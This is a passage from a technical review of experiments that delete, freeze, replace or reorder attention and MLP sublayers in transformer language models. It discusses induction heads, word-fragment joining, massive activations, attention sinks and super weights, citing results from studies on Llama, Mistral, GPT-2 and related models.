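| Mistral-7B | 12 attention sublayers | 0.5 billion | 67.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 MLPs | 0.7 billion | 66.9% |

In Llama-2-13B, deleting attention still lowers the score less than deleting MLPs. In Llama-2-70B, deleting MLPs does better by one point, and in Mistral-7B the scores are nearly equal although the MLP deletion removes about 40% more weights. So the claim that attention is more expendable holds well per sublayer but only sometimes per weight. Engineers also have reason to prefer deleting attention because it takes longer to run. In LLaMA-7B, an attention sublayer takes nearly twice as long as an MLP sublayer on texts of about 3,000 tokens, and about three times as long at 7,000.

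### Letting a search choose between them

He and colleagues also ranked attention and MLP sublayers together by score and deleted the lowest-scoring ones. This procedure removed only attention sublayers until about 14 were gone from Mistral-7B and 18 from Llama-2-13B, and then began to remove MLPs as well. Llama-2-13B kept 90% of its MMLU score with 31 of its 80 sublayers deleted.

*FINERCUT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured damage at the model's output instead. Its search deletes one sublayer at a time, as SLEB does with blocks, and always picks the one whose removal keeps the next-token probabilities closest to the full model's. With a quarter of all sublayers deleted, average accuracy on eight tests fell from 75.5% to 74.1% in Llama-3-70B and from 68.0% to 60.1% in Llama-3-8B. Most of the deleted sublayers were attention sublayers, in long runs of consecutive layers. Llama-3-70B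 lost all its attention sublayers from layer 40 to layer 70, so more than 20 MLPs run in a row with no attention between them.

That cut removed 25% of the sublayers but only 13% of the weights, from 70.5 to 61.1 billion. Removing about 34 attention sublayers and 6 MLPs would account for the 9.4 billion weights lost. The search counts every sublayer as one, regardless of its size. For cuts of up to 40%, it also considered only the last 60% of the layers, which partly explains why the deleted attention sublayers are late in the model. This restriction doesn't explain why the search favored removing attention over MLPs within that range.

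In Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, the search divided its deletions more evenly between attention and expert sublayers, and accuracy fell by 17%. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a sublayer with several MLPs has so much capacity that the model does not learn to spread the processing of one attention output over many sublayers. They did not test this, and Mixtral is the only mixture-of-experts model in the study. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that late attention sublayers can be removed from every transformer.

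### Freezing and replacing other tokens' states

Late attention may be removable because each position has already collected the information it needs by then. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2024) tested this in four open-weight models with 32 layers each, namely Llama 2 7B, Mistral-7B, Yi-6B, and the mathematics model Llemma-7B. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz altered only the streams of the tokens before the current position, starting at some layer $k$. In one version, they froze those streams so that every later layer read them as they stood at layer $k$. In another, they replaced the streams at layer $k$ with random vectors of the same length, or shuffled their entries, and let the later layers process the result. They also skipped attention from a chosen layer to the top.

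| Change from layer $k$ up | What attention adds at a later layer $l$ |
|---|---|
| none | $a_l(x_l, X_l)$ |
| freeze the other tokens | $a_l(x_l, X_k)$ |
| replace the other tokens with noise | $a_l(x_l, N_l)$, where $N_l$ grows out of the noise |
| skip attention | 0 |

Freezing is a much milder change than deleting attention. The current position can still attend to any earlier token at every layer, using that layer's own weights, and loses only the further processing of those tokens. With noise, attention still runs but on misleading input, so noise can do harm that deletion would not.

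When the models had to name a country's capital, freezing the upper half of the layers left accuracy about the same, and adding noise to roughly the top 30% did no harm. Accuracy usually jumped from near chance to much higher values at one depth, between layer 8 and layer 25 depending on the model and the change. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also took the prompt "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the state of "Italy" with the state of "France" from another prompt. The models answered "Paris" if the swap came in early layers and "Rome" if it came in the top third, where the country's name had already affected the answer.

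On other tasks, the depths were later and less uniform. On SQuAD, where the model extracts an answer from a paragraph, Llama 2 7B tolerated freezing from layer 18 and skipping attention from layer 27. Yi-6B tolerated freezing from layer 25, and Mistral-7B only from layer 30. Neither Yi-6B nor Mistral-7B fully recovered from noise at any depth.

The difference between freezing and deletion is clearest in the arithmetic exercises. Llemma solved sums such as "1+2+3=" equally well when the tokens other than the one at the answer position were frozen from layer 16, but it tolerated noise only in the top 10% of the stack, and skipping attention reduced it to chance in every case. The digits therefore needed no further processing after mid-stack, but the answer position was apparently still drawing information from them near the top. Scoring required an exact match, so some failures with attention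 skipped could come from models that computed the right digit but did not print it. The sensitivity to noise also suggests that the answer position uses the digits late, though noise can disrupt a model that would have worked without that input.

### Fixed patterns instead of chosen ones

Attention does two things that an experimenter can separate. It mixes information from other positions into the stream, and it chooses the weights of that mixture according to the text. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, removed only the choice. For each attention head $h$, they recorded the matrix of weights $A_i^h$ on each text $i$ of a collection $D$ and replaced it everywhere with the average:

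$$C^h = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} A_i^h$$

A head altered this way always gives the previous position, for example, the same weight regardless of the word there, but it still passes on that word's content. The researchers applied this to BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, three older model families that read a whole text in both directions, and trained a small classifier on the frozen model for each of six tasks. With every head fixed, scores fell by 8% on average and by at most 20%. Fixing half the heads changed scores little and sometimes improved them.

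The results for the smaller RoBERTa model show how much fixing the attention pattern differs from deleting attention. The scores below use a different measure for each task, and the best possible score is 1.

| Attention weights | Acceptable grammar | Sentiment | Finding names | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chosen by the model | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| fixed at their average | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
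| all zero | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

Nearly all of attention's benefit for finding names came from some fixed mixture of neighbouring words, while judging grammar also depended on the choice of weights. About 90% of the averaged matrices put much of their weight on the token itself and its neighbours, which explains why an average can replace them.

The classifiers read every layer of the altered models, so training may have recovered information that the models themselves could no longer use. Hassid and colleagues also found that better models lost more performance when their attention weights were fixed. Text-generating models often have to find a name that appears at a different place in each prompt, and a fixed attention pattern cannot do this.

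### The first attention sublayer

Models generally tolerate the removal of an attention sublayer, but the first one is a clear exception. Kim, Na and colleagues (2025), in *First Attentions Last*, removed attention from one GPT-2 block at a time and measured perplexity on four text collections. Perplexity rose far more when they removed it from the first block than from any later one. The gradient of the loss was also largest at the first attention output, so small changes there have the strongest effect on the prediction.

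They separated the two routes by which attention affects a block as well. In one version of GPT-2 they removed all attention. In another they kept every attention output in the stream but hid it from the MLP of the same block, which turns the block into

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + a_l(x_l, X_l) + m_l(x_l)$$

the parallel form that Pythia uses from the start. This did much less damage than removing all attention, although perplexity still rose considerably. Later blocks can evidently use attention output that the nearest MLP never received, but the intact GPT-2 does rely on the immediate connection.

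Kim and colleagues then trained new models in which every later MLP receives the output of the first attention sublayer instead of the attention output from its own block. These models reached lower perplexity than models with the standard design. As with healed models, this result is weak evidence about how GPT-2 itself uses its first attention sublayer.

### Why late attention adds so little

Saikumar and Varghese offer an explanation that they call the attention suppression hypothesis: during pretraining, deep attention sublayers learn to mute their own output. They compared the length of each attention output with the length of the stream it joins, in the 40-layer LLaMA-13B:

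$$r_l = \frac{\sum \|a_l\|}{\sum \|x_l\|}$$

The ratio was about 1.4 in the first layer, 0.3 in layers 5 to 16, below 0.15 after layer 22, and 0.08 at the top.

They then derive a test that needs only the weights. Attention compares positions through two learned matrices, $W_q$ for the position that is looking and $W_k$ for the positions it looks at. Their score, Gate-Norm, is the overall size of the product:

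$$m_l = \|W_q W_k^{\top}\|_F$$

If this is small, all the comparison scores are close to zero, so the softmax gives every position nearly the same weight. The output is then nearly the average of the value vectors at all positions. Once we subtract that average, which shifts all tokens equally, the sublayer changes the direction of the residual stream by an amount at most proportional to $m_l$.

The last step is the weak one, because deleting the sublayer also deletes the average, which may be large and depends on the text. In a language model, the average also differs between positions, since each position averages only over itself and the tokens before it. A small $m_l$ therefore shows that a sublayer does not select between tokens, but it does not show how much the sublayer adds.

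The score works well in practice. With 16 of 40 attention sublayers deleted from the first LLaMA-13B, average accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 66.4% for a cosine score that needs sample texts and 67.8% for the intact model. The two scores selected 12 of the same 16 sublayers. Deleting sublayers at random was disastrous, but this is a weak baseline because three random draws of ten from 40 have a 58% chance of including the first sublayer at least once. Both scores mostly select late attention sublayers, so a more informative baseline would be to delete late attention sublayers without any score.

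The timing of the pattern is evidence against learned suppression as its main cause. He and colleagues had tracked MAP-Neo-7B, an open model with published checkpoints, at intervals of 500 billion training tokens. Attention scored lower than the MLPs at every checkpoint and changed slowly, while the MLP scores rose. Any suppression could have happened before the first checkpoint, but *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that attention is also redundant in randomly initialized models. These models have no abilities to lose, so redundancy in them can only mean that attention changes the residual stream very little.

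Averaging alone could produce this. Attention averages vectors, which an MLP does not do, and the mean of 100 unrelated vectors of equal length is only a tenth as long as each of them. The residual stream's growth with depth would lower the ratio further. If attention keeps adding a vector of length 3 while the stream grows from 10 to 37.5, $r_l$ falls from 0.3 to 0.08 without any muting.

The 2026 study names three causes: sparse attention patterns, token vectors that have become too similar, and small attention outputs. The first conflicts with the Gate-Norm account, in which idle attention is spread evenly. A head can also add almost nothing when its $W_q W_k^{\top}$ is large, if it puts nearly all its weight on one uninformative token (an attention sink). Measuring how concentrated the attention weights are in the removable sublayers, and how large the output vectors are, would help decide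 between the two explanations.

Late attention sublayers contribute less than earlier ones but are still active. When Gate-Norm was used to delete attention sublayers from Llama-3.1-8B, WikiText-2 perplexity rose from 6.3 with one deleted to 7.7 with seven and 15.7 with 13. In the closely related Llama-3-8B, multiple-choice accuracy fell by less than two points after 12 deletions. Some of that stability may also come from self-repair, in which later sublayers compensate for the deleted ones.

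### Gathering early and processing later

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz propose that a model first collects information from other tokens and then processes it internally. Most of the evidence from short questions with short answers fits this proposal. The current position can do without much of its late attention, and removing the first attention sublayer does more damage than removing any other. Deleting an MLP sublayer usually hurts more than deleting an attention sublayer. One reason, according to the 2026 study, is that models without MLPs lose the ability to tell tokens apart. The evidence does not support a fixed boundary between the two phases. Llemma needed to attend to the digits until almost the last layer, and Mistral-7B needed nearly all its layers to extract answers from a paragraph.

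Attention in block $l$ can read only what the blocks below $l$ have computed at earlier positions. If an experimenter deletes all attention above layer 20, whatever the model computes above layer 20 at one position can affect later positions only through the token it writes there. A one-word answer seldom depends on attention reading those late results directly, but a long solution might, so the account seems most likely to fail on long solutions. The evidence from GSM8K is mixed. Llama 3.1 70B seems to make little direct use of late results from earlier positions, since its late layers barely affected later tokens, but Qwen3-8B depended heavily on single attention heads in its last layer.

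Copying and long-context retrieval test a different part of the two-stage account. To copy a passage, the model must find a new source position for each token it writes, so a fixed attention pattern would fail. The model could still search in early layers, as Llama-3.1-8B seems to do in key-value retrieval. The two-stage account would be in doubt if deleting late attention left multiple-choice scores intact but made retrieval fail as the distance to the source grew.

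In one kind of retrieval model, MLPs are easier to remove than attention, which reverses the usual order. E5-Mistral turns a whole text into a single vector, so that a search engine can compare it with a query. In *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025), deleting 16 attention sublayers reduced its scores on several retrieval tests almost to zero, while deleting 16 MLPs left it moderately effective. Removing half the attention sublayers is also too much for Llama-3-8B on multiple-choice questions, so the collapse alone is not surprising. It is more surprising that E5-Mistral tolerated losing 16 MLPs, since losing eight was enough to halve Mistral-7B's margin above chance. Summarizing a text in one vector apparently depends more on collecting information across positions than on the MLP processing that follows, so which type of sublayer can be removed depends partly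 on what the model has to produce.

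## What early layers supply to later ones

GPT-2 depends more on its first attention sublayer than on any other, and deleting the first block ruined every model that Lad and colleagues tested. The usual explanation is that early layers produce something that later layers use, but deletion alone cannot establish this.

### The preparation claim

The claim is that an earlier component writes a feature into the residual stream, and that a later component reads the feature and needs it to do its job. Suppose the earlier component contributes $v = v_\phi + v_{\text{rest}}$ to the stream, where $v_\phi$ carries the feature, and let $x$ be the stream with $v$ included. If the claim is true, the later component should fail on $x - v_\phi$ but still work on $x - v_{\text{rest}}$. Deleting the earlier component leaves $x - v_\phi - v_{\text{rest}}$, so a failure after deletion could come from the loss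 of either part.

The standard example is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied at Anthropic. If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, an induction head makes B more likely to come next. It works in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at B's position attends to the position before it and adds a vector that encodes "preceded by A".
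2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A compares the current token with these marks, so B's position gets a high attention weight.
3. The induction head copies B's identity to the current position, which raises B's logit.

One ordinary attention layer cannot do this. An attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions it compares, and before any layer has run, B's vector contains no information about the token before it.

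Suppose a six-layer model has its only previous-token head in block 2 and its only induction head in block 4. The preparation claim then predicts:

| Alteration | Layer program | Does the model still copy B? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete block 2 | (1, 3, 4, 5, 6) | No, B has no mark |
| Delete the MLP of block 2 | (1, 2ᴬ, 3, 4, 5, 6) | Yes |
| Delete block 3 | (1, 2, 4, 5, 6) | Yes |
| Swap blocks 2 and 3 | (1, 3, 2, 4, 5, 6) | Yes |
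| Move block 4 ahead of block 2 | (1, 4, 2, 3, 5, 6) | No, the mark comes too late |
| Delete block 4 | (1, 2, 3, 5, 6) | No, nothing reads the mark |

The damage should also be selective. Without the mark, the model should still predict "Obama" after "Barack", which it learned in training, but fail to complete token pairs that appear only in the prompt. If the model fails on all text, it has lost more than the mark.

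Olsson and colleagues tested the missing feature directly by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key vector at a position (the vector that attention compares with the current token) with the key from the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. The altered keys give the head information about the preceding token without an earlier layer. One-layer models normally develop little in-context learning, which Olsson and colleagues measure by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. With the altered keys, one-layer models developed it, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. Information about the preceding token is therefore enough for in-context learning in a one-layer model that trains with it, but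 the experiment did not restore this information to a trained model that had lost it.

*Phase Space Attention* (2026) shows that deletion results can be hard to interpret even in a study of induction. It modifies attention so that a single layer can perform induction, then switches the modification off in trained models. In models of up to eight layers, switching it off in the first block alone reduced performance about as much as switching it off everywhere, with a difference of at most 0.011. In a 16-layer model with a strong form of the modification, the degradation was 0.656 for the first block and 0.921 for all blocks, so later layers also contributed. The paper notes that the first-block figures combine two effects, the loss of the feature and the unfamiliar input that every later layer then receives.

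### Four stages of depth

Lad and colleagues offer a broader account that divides the whole stack into four stages. They used measurements on 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, in addition to the deletions and swaps.

| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Severe damage from deletion, and attention to nearby tokens |
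| Feature engineering | Build features of meaning | Word sense is easiest to read from the stream in the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress tokens become common near the end, and MLP outputs grow |

Feature engineering was tested with linear classifiers trained to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. The classifiers were most accurate in the middle layers, where the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions. From around the midpoint, the predictions became more certain and moved towards the final ones. Token-promoting neurons were densest at about 85% of the model's depth.

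These measurements describe what is present at each depth but don't show that one stage needs the previous stage's output. A classifier can find word senses in the residual stream even if no later layer uses them. The deletion results don't help much either, since most middle layers can be deleted one at a time with little effect. Lad and colleagues call the boundaries between stages approximate and expect several stages to overlap within a layer.

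Their evidence for the first stage is more specific. They gave models 16-token inputs whose last four tokens formed one word, such as "refurbishments", and compared the attention patterns with those on inputs without such a word. In Pythia 2.8B, head 5 in layer 2 attended from the word's last token to its earlier tokens, most strongly to the first. They call such heads subjoiner heads. Early layers in general also attended mostly to nearby tokens, and this preference weakened with depth.

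### Is the first layer only an embedding?

Lad and colleagues treat the first layer separately from this joining of fragments. They state that its output depends only on the current token, so that it acts as an extended embedding, and that the joining starts immediately afterwards. Taken literally, this cannot be right for a standard transformer. Write $e_t$ for the embedding at position $t$ and $E_t$ for the embeddings before it. The first block of GPT-2 adds

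$$a_1(e_t, E_t) + m_1\big(e_t + a_1(e_t, E_t)\big)$$

and both terms depend on $E_t$ unless attention ignores it. In Pythia, where the two sublayers run in parallel, the MLP term is $m_1(e_t)$ and really does depend only on the current token. The attention term still doesn't.

Some evidence suggests that the first block mostly re-encodes the current token. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in GPT-2 small, uses the first MLP's output on the embedding, rather than the raw embedding, as the token's effective representation. However, *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) finds that the weights of GPT-2's first attention sublayer have structure suited to joining neighbouring tokens.

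The extended-embedding account must also be precise about what deletion removes. When the first block is deleted, the original embedding stays in the residual stream, so the model still has the current token's identity, but not in the form later layers usually receive. Deletion doesn't show whether those layers are missing a feature or just receiving an unfamiliar input.

### Direct evidence on joining word fragments

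The term "detokenization" comes from 2022 work that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer splits into "Libert" and "arian". *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that a representation of the whole word appears at its last token, and that MLP sublayers supply it before it becomes visible in the residual stream.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the process more precisely, mainly in Llama 2 7B. They took words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole and split them artificially, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". They then measured the cosine similarity, in a late layer, between the stream for the split word and the stream for the intact word, which they call canonicity. Canonicity tracks the model's behaviour well. Among the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity, the model's top next token matched the one for the intact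 word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

They then paired words that end in the same fragment but differ in how well the model joins their fragments. For example, "po" + "or" closely matches "poor" (0.91), but "err" + "or" only weakly matches "error" (0.48). In each pair, the last position starts with the same embedding, so any difference there must come through attention. Copying the second block's attention output from the successful run into the failed run, at the last position only, closed 53% of the gap to the successful word's representation. Copying any component of the first block had no effect.

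For pairs that share the first fragment, such as "folder" and "food" split after "fo", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the second block's MLP output closed 53%. So attention brings over information about the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines it with information about the current one. In ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same attention output mattered about one-eighth as much as for split words.

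Busigin and Pinter found both steps in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each position needed five to ten. In Llama 2 7B, words split into two pieces were mostly complete after the third block, and words split into six pieces after the seventh. The positions in between relayed information towards the end of the word.

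This is good evidence for preparation in the exact sense, because the experimenters transferred one component's output at one position and the corresponding word appeared. But the evidence covers only artificially split words. Rare names and technical terms that always occupy several tokens have no unsplit form to compare with.

Joining word fragments does not explain why predictions collapse when the first block is deleted. In Llama 2 7B, the useful transfer of information between fragments happens in the second block. Many common words are also single tokens that need no joining, so losing this step should mainly damage split words, whereas deleting the first block makes predictions fail everywhere.

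### Unfamiliar size and direction

The simplest alternative explanation is that removing a layer gives later layers vectors unlike those they received in training. In *Prune&Comp*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that every layer in Llama 2 7B and Llama-3-8B increases the magnitude of the residual stream, with the largest increase, over 70%, in the early layers. *Ghosted Layers* (2026) likewise attributes much of the damage from pruning to a mismatch between what a surviving layer receives and what it was trained to process.

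Normalization makes the effect of deleting an early block larger than it might seem. Suppose the stream has two entries. If the embedding is (1, 2) and the first block adds (9, 0), the stream becomes (10, 2), and dividing by its root mean square, about 7.21, gives (1.39, 0.28). Without the first block, the stream stays at (1, 2), its root mean square is 1.58, and the normalized vector is (0.63, 1.26). The second entry is then 4.6 times as large when it reaches the next block, even though the deleted block added nothing to it.

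The stream vector is also shorter, so later additions change its direction more. The last column below gives the angle if a later block adds (3, 0).

| Stream | After normalization | Turn caused by adding (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact: (10, 2) | (1.39, 0.28) | 2.6° |
| First block deleted: (1, 2) | (0.63, 1.26) | 36.9° |
| Deleted, original length restored: (4.56, 9.12) | (0.63, 1.26) | 13.1° |

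Restoring the length reduces the excess turning but doesn't reduce the error in the next block's input, because normalization cancels any rescaling. Correcting that input requires changing its direction.

Part of the missing direction may be the same for every text. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives a small example, a transformer trained to continue number sequences. Replacing the output of its first-layer heads with their average output raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The heads therefore supplied mostly a constant. Deleting them, unlike mean ablation, would remove that constant.

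### Massive activations and attention sinks

Some of the constants in real models are very large. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest entry in the middle of Llama 2 7B's stream is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. The model has at most four of these massive activations in a text. They always occur in the same two of its 4,096 dimensions, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

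At a token with an entry of 2,600, normalization divides every entry by at least 2,600/√4096, or about 41. An ordinary entry of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.005 or less. Later layers therefore receive almost the same vector there, whatever the token was. In a 2026 conference talk, *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, Qiu proposes that the purpose of such outliers is to rescale the ordinary entries in this way.

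These tokens become attention sinks, positions that receive most of a head's attention in layer after layer. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it cannot attend to nothing, but it can put the weight on a sink, where it is harmless. Suppose a head compares the current position with ten tokens, and the scores are 5 for the sink and 0 for the other nine. The softmax gives the sink 94% of the weight and the other nine tokens 6% together. If the sink's score falls to 0, the other nine receive 90%. The head then adds about 16 times as much of their content to the stream, even though those tokens have not changed.

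To test how much the model relies on these values, Sun and colleagues set them to zero in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run normally. In Llama 2 7B, perplexity became too large to record, and average accuracy on five question sets fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary entries did no harm. Setting the massive values to their average over other texts also did no harm, with accuracy at 68.94%, so the model needs these values even though they don't have to carry any information about the text.

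*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeats the tests that set massive activations to zero or to their mean on more model families, including GPT-2, OPT-6.7B and Phi-2, and questions whether removing these activations always does damage. According to *House of Cards* (2024), massive activations in Mistral-7B occur at the first full stop, but they move to the start if the text begins with the beginning-of-sequence token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that models trained with larger attention heads form stronger attention sinks.

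A single early block can be the source of both massive activations and attention sinks. In Llama-3-8B, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed the MLP's contribution to the beginning-of-sequence token in what it calls the first layer. The massive activations disappeared, and no sinks formed in any layer. *House of Cards*, which mainly studies the same model, places the origin in the MLP of layer 2, so the two papers may number the layers differently. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build their massive activations in more than one stage, and removing a single stage has only part of the effect.

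Which block creates the massive activations matters for explaining why the model collapses when the first block is deleted. If the second block creates them, as it apparently does in Llama 2 7B, then deleting the first block leaves their source in place. They might still fail to form, since the second block would receive an unfamiliar input, but this would need testing. Deleting the second block of Llama 2 7B raises a different problem. That block also joins word fragments, so the deletion would remove a genuine feature along with the constant that the massive activations supply.

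### Single weights

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting just one weight to zero raised perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduced accuracy on question sets to the level of guessing. According to Apple, where most of the researchers worked, this weight usually sits in the output matrix of an early MLP, where it produces one very large activation that residual connections carry to later layers. Without that activation, the model gives far too much probability to very common words such as "the".

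*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) repeated the test in five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all of them. In OLMo-7B it rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on ARC-Easy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so multiple-choice accuracy again reflected little of the damage. In five other models, the researchers picked weights by size alone, and removing them had no measurable effect. A large weight is therefore not necessarily a super weight, and models where the search found no super weight may not have one.

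*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern in mixture-of-experts models, where a very small number of experts are crucial.

A block that holds a super weight will look indispensable in any deletion test, but the test reveals little about the rest of the block, which may contain hundreds of millions of weights. Later layers depend on the activation the block creates, so in a loose sense the block does prepare something for them. But if that activation is nearly the same for every text, the block supplies a fixed value rather than the result of processing the prompt.

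### Restoring one thing at a time

These explanations predict different results if an experimenter deletes an early block and then restores only one of the things it supplied. Several published experiments come close to doing this.

| What the experimenters restored | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the stream | Llama-3-8B without 7 of its 32 layers | Average perplexity fell from 58.4 to 37.4 (8.5 in the intact model) |
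| The average massive activations | Llama 2 7B with those values overwritten | No measurable loss |
| The activation made by a super weight | Models with that weight set to zero | Partial recovery |
| One attention output at one position | Llama 2 7B on badly joined words | 53% of the gap closed |

The first result comes from Chen and colleagues, who multiplied the stream by one fixed number at each cut. It shows that the stream's size accounts for only part of the damage, as the two-entry example would suggest. They chose which layers to delete by Block Influence, which tends to select deep ones, so the result may not apply to the first block. They also report much larger improvements, in one case from an average perplexity of 2,840 to 25, but in those runs they rescaled the stream after each deletion, before choosing the next layer. Much of the gain may therefore come from deleting different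 layers.

Yu and colleagues set the super weight to zero, then wrote its usual activation back into the layer where that activation first appears, and the model only partly recovered. Some of the weight's influence must therefore pass through other routes. The massive-activation result shows that constants are enough in a model whose early blocks have all run, but it doesn't show that the same constants would be enough with a block missing.

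A decisive test of what the first block supplies would be to delete it and try four repairs separately. The experimenter could restore the length of the residual stream vector at each position, insert the average massive activations at the sink tokens, add the block's average output for each token across many contexts, or add only the named feature. Recovery with the per-token average, but not with the length or sink repairs, would strongly support the extended-embedding account. If the model recovered only on text that needs the named feature, and only when that feature was present, the preparation claim would hold in its exact form.

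### What early layers contribute to mental arithmetic

*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025), a study of arithmetic, comes close to applying the per-token test to many blocks at once. The researchers gave models prompts such as "42 + 20 - 15 =" that require an immediate one-token answer. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which both have 32 layers and encode every number used as a single token.

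Their first method, context-aware mean ablation (CAMA), replaces the stream after the first $L$ blocks. For each position $t$, they average the stream over many prompts $x'$ of the same form that have the same token $x_t$ at that position:

$$\tilde{x}_t^{(L)} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \mid x'_t = x_t}\big[x_t'^{(L)}\big]$$

In "42 + 20 - 15 =", the vector at "20" is replaced by its average over prompts with 20 as the second number and random first and third numbers. The average still encodes the number 20, its position and the fact that the prompt is a sum of this form, but nothing about 42 or 15.

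The second method, attention-based peeking (ABP), blocks chosen attention connections in the layers above. Mamidanna and colleagues first allowed only the last token to attend to the others, then narrowed the range of layers where it could. In the remaining layers, each token could attend only to itself and to the beginning-of-sequence token. They always kept the connection to that token because cutting it severely degraded the model's performance, as the work on attention sinks would predict.

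When Llama-3-8B added three numbers, averaging away its first 15 blocks caused almost no loss of faithfulness, meaning accuracy on the problems that the full model solves. Averaging away 16 made the model fail. With the first 15 averaged away, the last token needed access to the other tokens only in the 16th and 17th layers, and the rest of the computation happened at its own position. The same reduced model also handled several other operations.

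| Problem | Llama-3-8B, full accuracy | Llama-3-8B, faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B, full accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 97.4% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 31.2% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| A + B | 96.2% | 85.4% | 95.3% | 77.1% |
| A × B | 93.7% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 50.3% |

The two chosen layers also matter in the otherwise intact Llama-3-8B. Blocking the last token's attention to the other tokens in the 16th layer alone caused a large drop in accuracy on every operation, and doing so in the 17th affected all but two. The reduced model needs very few of the attention heads in these two layers. For A + B + C, accuracy was still 95.5% after the researchers removed 59 of the 64 heads, and three of the important heads each attended to a different one of the three numbers.

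CAMA's success depends on what it preserves, and the replacements that failed make this clear. The researchers tried four other ways to keep information about the other numbers out of the first 15 blocks:

- copying each token's embedding straight past them, which amounts to deleting them
- averaging over random tokens instead of prompts of the same form
- letting each token attend only to itself and the beginning-of-sequence token
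- running each token through the blocks alone, with only the beginning-of-sequence token before it

All four gave a faithfulness of zero. So deleting the blocks destroys the ability, while replacing their output with a suitable average preserves almost all of it. CAMA also removes the calculations that combine the three numbers, so losing those calculations cannot be what causes the collapse after deletion.

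The third replacement is also evidence against lost sinks as a full explanation. The beginning-of-sequence token comes first and can attend only to itself, so its stream should be the same as in the full model, including the massive activations. Each number also still passes through every early MLP, yet the model failed. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that early layers do general work on the task, such as registering that the prompt is an arithmetic problem of a certain form, and that this work requires attention to the rest of the prompt. An unfamiliar stream could still contribute to the failure, because blocking attention in 15 layers also changes the mixture that each head adds. But the result rules out the idea that these early blocks only re-encode each token separately.

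The general work seems to happen quite early. Performance suffered when the researchers switched from averaging to the restricted attention within the first seven blocks, but switching somewhat later did much less harm.

The pattern is weaker in older models. In Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B, the researchers averaged away only nine blocks, the last token needed seven or eight layers of access, and faithfulness on A + B was 62% and 65%. The Llama result also depends on how the problem is presented. The Llama version kept 100% faithfulness on "The sum of A and B is", but it solved almost none of the problems about people exchanging cookies or the short Python programs, although the full Llama-3-8B solved more than 99% of them. These prompts may need early layers to make connections between particular tokens that averaging erases. They may also just need more than two layers of access for the last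 token. The published test changes both at once, so it can't separate the two explanations.

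## Reordering, skipping and repeating layers in one model

Deleting an early block can disrupt every layer after it, but changes to middle layers do much less damage. Lad and colleagues swapped neighbouring middle layers with little effect. Sun and colleagues rearranged the whole middle of the stack at once, mainly in Llama 2 7B and the 24-layer BERT-Large.

### Altering the whole middle of the stack

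Sun and colleagues kept the outer layers in place and altered everything between them, starting with a short stretch at the centre and widening it towards both ends. In a seven-layer model with the middle five layers altered, the operations would look like this:

| Operation | Layer program |
|---|---|
| Skip the middle | (1, 7) |
| Copy the central layer | (1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 7) |
| Reverse the order | (1, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 7) |
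| Shuffle the order | for example (1, 4, 2, 6, 3, 5, 7) |
| Run in parallel | 1, then the average of layers 2–6 on the same input, then 7 |
| Loop the parallel layers | as above, with the average fed back in and the step run three times |

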